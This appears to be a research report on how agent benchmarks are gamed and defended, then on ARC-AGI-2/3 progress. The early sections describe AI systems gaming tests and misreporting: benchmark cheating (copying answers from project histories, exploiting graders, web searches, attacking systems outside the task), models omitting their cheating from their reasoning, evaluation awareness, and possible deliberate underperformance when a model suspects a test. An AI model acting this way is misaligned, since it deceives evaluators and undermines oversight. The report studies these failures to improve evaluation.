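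*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI auditor that tries to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Because BenchJack cheats deliberately, its scores indicate what is possible rather than what ordinary models have achieved. It could study each benchmark's code in advance, but its cheats used only information and actions available to a model during the test.

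Real cases are usually less extreme. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose announced score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from project histories, and counting those as failures would lower its score to about 61%.

### Isolation and hidden tests

The most direct defence is to keep the agent away from the answers and the grader. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI cuts the network connection and deletes all project history dated after the bug report. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because working programmers look things up online. Sixteen of the 500 problems don't run reliably on Epoch AI's computers, some because their tests need a network, so Epoch AI leaves them out.

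A model's developers may have to block cheating on a benchmark themselves before they can report a score. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two new models, says that all four agent benchmarks it used let models find solutions in project histories or through web searches. The developers removed the histories, then searched their models' runs for cheating and found no significant amount.

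Isolation is hard to add once a benchmark is built. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark they had broken. The repairs stopped nearly all the original cheats, but another BenchJack run found new ones, and only four benchmarks became much harder to cheat. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of vulnerable tasks below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a cleverer attacker might find cheats that BenchJack missed. SWE-bench Verified remained highly vulnerable because its grader relies on test results produced in a place that the agent's own code can affect, which only a redesign would fix.

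Hiding the tests stops an agent from writing code that fits only the test cases. But because SWE-bench Verified's tests were hidden, a correct solution could fail for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. The designer can avoid this by putting every requirement in the instructions, but then the benchmark no longer tests whether an agent can work out what a user wants.

### Running an agent that does nothing

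A check that takes much less work is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the booking records are unchanged, which is also true if the agent never replies. The do-nothing agent therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

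A real agent can fail these tasks by changing the ticket, so subtracting 38 points from every score would be a mistake. A designer could instead report the two kinds of task separately and require the agent to tell the customer why it refused. The check only catches points awarded for inaction, so it would have missed another 2% of the airline tasks, which an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

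### Trying to cheat before release

Designers can look for less obvious faults by attacking their own graders. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Cognition did this for a coding benchmark. Each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution, then writes a correct solution that differs from the official one to see whether the grader rejects it. Few other checks look for both kinds of error. However, the method takes a lot of an expert's time, and it finds only the tricks that the author, or the AI agent helping, thinks of.

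### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can also read the record of what an agent did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tasks, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. AISI uses a language model to scan the records, and staff also review them by hand.

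Reviewers have to judge cheating by a model's actions, because the model's own account is not enough. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and they had often left it out of their written reasoning. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt to cheat only when the commands make the purpose clear, and people check every case that the AI reviewers find. This rule reduces false accusations but will miss cheating that looks like ordinary work. AISI likewise treats its counts as minimums, and says that the extra checking delays its results.

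### Marking as a maintainer would

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also changes what earns a mark by requiring solutions good enough for a project's maintainer to accept. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. At that rate, the first version's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours.

The grader still runs tests, but it also checks that the agent has left unrelated code alone and that any tests the agent wrote fail on the original, faulty program. A language model judges qualities such as readability. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that misses one scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria met. Another model adapts the official tests to the names the agent chose, so that a solution doesn't fail over a function name. This makes the tests fairer, but the model may adapt them incorrectly.

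Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same fault wherever else it occurs. It separates models much better than version 1.1. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0, with Claude Opus 5.5 first on both.

Some of the blocking criteria are open to dispute. In one task from the first version, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to care about that, but someone who only needs a working program could argue that the benchmark wrongly rejected a correct solution, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

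Maintainers also disagree with one another. METR's reviewers, for example, rejected nearly a third of the human patches that projects had accepted. Writing the criteria in advance makes the marking consistent, but another maintainer might have written different criteria.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the quality of the grading. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe the figure in one place as covering wrongly accepted solutions and elsewhere as covering all grading errors. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the previous version "Not enough info".

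### When a model suspects a test

Even a reliable grader can only score what a model does during the test, and recent models often recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it didn't recognise it.

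A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for tests of conduct. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness, and less when researchers strengthened it. Good behaviour in a test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in ordinary use, a concern that Apollo Research (2026) also raises. Tests of ability are less affected, because recognising a test doesn't give a model skills it lacks. But a model that suspects it is being tested could deliberately score below its real ability. A model that solves a task honestly under observation may also still take a shortcut when it thinks nobody is checking.

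## How the ARC-AGI tests were beaten and what that shows

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 used hidden test sets and unfamiliar tasks designed to resist blind search, and ARC-AGI-3 also counted moves. AI systems still beat ARC-AGI-2 within two years. They nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months, but only when the surrounding software let them remember enough of what they had done.

### From 3% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2

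In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to mean much. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. High scores came later in the offline competition, where programs run on limited hardware without an internet connection. The winning score there rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results the ARC Prize Foundation released on 4 December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

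The start-up Poetiq built a harness around a commercial model. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, about 15 points above the previous best, after changing its prompt and code. Each puzzle cost less than $8.

| Date | System | Score | Puzzles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
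| Spring 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | Semi-private | Chollet and colleagues |
| November 2025 | NVARC, offline | 24% | Private | Chollet and colleagues |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 in Poetiq's harness | 75% | Public | The Decoder |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Semi-private | Vahdati and colleagues |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, offline | 91.25% | Private | Faisal |

The two offline results are the easiest to compare, since both come from the private puzzles under contest limits. Yi-Chia Chen competed as Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Four teams passed the 85% target, so Chen's result wasn't a fluke. The award alone would not prove that anyone had reached the target, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) had promised the prize to the top score in the contest's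 final year. The average participant in the foundation's human study succeeded on about two-thirds of attempts.

### How the offline entries worked

NVARC won in 2025 with a model of 4 billion weights. A year later, competitors were using far larger models. Frieder describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 350 gigabytes, too much for the contest's four graphics chips. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the remaining ones at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original.

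For each puzzle, several agents worked separately, writing programs and testing them on the examples. Another agent inspected their solutions and revised the candidate answers. This system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard within the 12-hour limit. If a run covers all 240 hidden puzzles, the system has an average of three minutes per puzzle. People take about five minutes, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

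Berman's 2025 solver used a commercial model in a similar loop of proposing, testing and revising, and scored 29.4%. This suggests that much of the later rise in scores came from better models. Frieder, however, attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, training and software rather than any single component.

Some of the puzzles can be solved without a large model. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It scored higher than NVARC's model with about a fiftieth as many weights, though on a different hidden set. About a third of the puzzles therefore probably don't require broad knowledge of the world.

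The offline contest for ARC-AGI-3 allows nine hours on one graphics chip, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's June entry, The Duck, which won a mid-season prize. It was a successor to StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview using guided search. The Duck instead runs a language model with 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running short Python programs. The model can look at a game as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that picks out regions of the screen. When its record of play grows too long, the software drops the oldest messages.

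Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the model and that it did better when it improvised. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. Reki, which placed second in June, asked a model to look at pictures of the board and choose its next one to four actions. It also refreshed a written memory about every ten steps and stopped clicking on types of object that never responded. The third-placed entry, forge, included code for comparing several candidate actions, but all of that code was switched off in its best run.

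Frieder's entry for the games relied more on written records. Each agent tested its ideas about the rules with short batches of actions, then saved the confirmed rules, the rejected ideas and any useful programs in files. It could reread these files after earlier messages had disappeared from its working memory. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which uses different hidden games from those that decided Tufa Labs' win. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

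### What a model remembers between moves

Commercial models made their gains on ARC-AGI-3 over a much shorter period. The best verified score at the March 2026 launch was 0.51%, according to Zeng and colleagues. The foundation later studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, 2026). Scores rose quickly from July, and from September the foundation reported results in two harnesses.

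| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
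| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

The scores up to September are for the semi-private games, and the later ones probably are too, since companies don't hand over their models for testing on the private set. ARC Prize also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, a score it probably got using its provider's harness.

The standard harness keeps only a model's notes between moves, while the provider's harness also keeps its hidden reasoning. Suppose a model discovers on move 12 that stepping on a blue square reverses the left and right keys. In the standard harness, it starts move 13 with a new frame and its notes. If the notes don't mention the reversal, the model may walk into a wall and have to rediscover the rule. The wasted moves lower its score for the level, and if it never recovers, it also loses every later level. In the provider's harness, the model would still have its reasoning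 from move 12.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. In the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the provider's harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, so extra reasoning made little difference once the software preserved the model's earlier work. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort level, it was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens in the provider's harness.

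Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", when it should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve. Hidden reasoning therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and keeping a fuller history of the game was probably enough to produce this gain.

ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models through the same minimal interface, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Both are useful, though the provider's harness is closer to the conditions people played under.

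The choice of harness also changes which model looks best. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the standard harness, but Astra has a perfect score in its provider's harness. ARC-AGI-3 still separates the leading models well in the standard harness but no longer does in the provider's harness, where it is saturated.

### General memory and specialised help

A harness can also contain knowledge that people gained by studying the games. In the foundation's earlier experiment, a specialised harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. If Astra's harness had worked like that, its scores should have varied widely across the hidden games.

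Even allowing for rounding, an average of 99.9% over 55 games means that the score on any one game cannot have been much below 92%. A single zero would have pulled the average down to 98.2% or less. The provider's harness also contains no rules or strategies for particular games. The comparison suggests that Astra was working out the rules itself, although it is not a clean test of the harnesses because Astra is a much stronger model than Opus 4.6.

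Some harnesses fall between these cases because they contain no information about any particular game but suit the format of ARC-AGI-3. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) investigates why such a harness can beat a general one even when both agents have the same information about the environment. The specialised harness sorts observations by level and attempt, and controls when the agent restarts. A person would learn similar habits from playing a few of the games, so this help carries over to new ARC-AGI-3 games but perhaps not to anything else.

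### Learning, practice or engineering

Harness engineering can greatly raise a model's score. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the official harness and 95.35% in the one built by Zeng and colleagues. The higher score is self-reported and includes replays of games on which Sol first scored below 80, but the replays alone are unlikely to explain the 82-point gain.

But engineering can't explain most of the rise between models. The best score in the foundation's own harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, and the models had to write their own notes throughout the later tests. Memory settings also helped some models much more than others. OpenAI said that preserving reasoning and condensing long histories tripled Sol's score. Even tripling the higher of Sol's official scores gives only about 40%, whereas Astra scored 99.9% with similar settings two months later.

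It is harder to establish whether the models became better at learning unfamiliar rules or developers trained them on enough similar games that the hidden ones were no longer unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check success, which gives a reason to suspect the training. The benchmark could have become such a field after the foundation released the first games in its summer 2025 preview. A developer could generate games, let a model play them, and reward it whenever the software registered a completed level.

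For ARC-AGI-2, practice very likely explains part of the rise, since competitors openly trained on generated puzzles and Gemini recognised the colour code. The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is more mixed. Opus 5 gained far more on the ARC-AGI-3 games than on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, which is consistent with practice on the format. But forge reports that results on the public games were a poor guide to the hidden leaderboard. The designers intended this, and it means practising on close copies of the public games should help less.

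*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether experience of some ARC tasks helps with others. It compared a version of the model Kimi K3.1 Pro that kept what it learned across a series of tasks with a version whose memory was reset. On tasks it had already seen, the version that kept its memory spent 37% less than the reset version on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% less on ARC-AGI-3. It saved nothing on new tasks from either benchmark. The model had learned about particular tasks but had not become a more efficient learner. This result is weak evidence about the effects of practice during training, which changes the model's weights and can involve millions of examples.

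Astra's notes are better evidence of learning during a game. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, positions and plans. In the game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record the order in which it would change two coloured mechanisms. In another game, it noted the turn number, its position and direction, and whether it was carrying anything. A player who had only memorised winning moves would not need such notes, but practice on similar games could have taught Astra to describe new ones in this way.

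The foundation's December results add evidence from mathematics. According to Faisal, the organisers say that recent proofs, including the one that Levent Alpöge and Claude found for the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, draw on the same abilities as the games: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If so, the gains extend beyond coloured grids. However, GPT-5.6 Sol could prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on the games.

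The results suggest that models have really got better at working out the rules of small, closed games, helped by better memory and probably by some practice. They can't show how much of that improvement would remain in an entirely different format. A developer could help settle this by training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like games and one without, and testing both on the hidden set. An outside tester can only try new formats and see how far the scores fall.

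### How many moves Astra needed

According to ARC Prize, Astra at maximum effort in the provider's harness beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves on average. At that rate, it would finish a level that takes the typical successful player 40 moves in about 19.

By the foundation's measure, Astra therefore needed less experience of the games than people did. *ARC-AGI-3* defines beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency on first contact, averaged over all the private games. Astra met this standard on the 55 semi-private games but has not played the fully private ones.

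The comparison is partly unfair to Astra, because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level. It is also partly unfair to the people, because they earned a bonus for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves. They had little reason to stop and plan when trying a key was quicker, whereas Astra could spend as long as it needed on each move.

A low move count also isn't enough to tell how a player saved moves. Astra could have recognised the rules sooner, planned a shorter route once it knew them, or started with better guesses because it had practised on similar games. Only recognising unfamiliar rules sooner is learning efficiency in Chollet's sense. Counting moves separately for the exploring and planning parts of each level would help distinguish these explanations, although players often do both at once.

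### The same models at Epoch AI's own work

Two weeks before the foundation announced its results, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in its provider's harness, averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more.

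Some of the contrast arises because ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with members of the public playing an unfamiliar game, while Epoch AI compared models with specialists doing their usual job. A model could learn a new game faster than most people and still lack an experienced researcher's judgement. However, two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

On research tasks, the models also made mistakes that the games would rarely expose. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. In a game, a player with the wrong theory soon presses a key and sees the prediction fail, and the software shows when the level is complete. A weak research report produces no such signal, so the writer has to notice that it needs more work.

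Epoch AI's test has limits too. One organisation's staff set the standard and judged the work, and the test covers only the kinds of task that organisation does. It is still useful evidence because nobody chose the tasks for being easy to mark. Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, so anyone relying on the index could easily have missed the 17-point difference between them at real work.

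### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation.

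This would address a limitation of the ARC-AGI-3 games, in which a player only has to discover rules that a designer has already written. An inventor may have to decide what is worth making, with no existing solution to find.

Marking will be harder as a result. If a program can identify good inventions, developers can use a similar program to reward a model during training, much as they could with games that signal when a level is complete. If people judge the inventions, the test will be slower and more expensive, and the judges may disagree about what counts as new. The designers will also need to know what is in a model's training data, because an idea that looks original to a judge may come from there.
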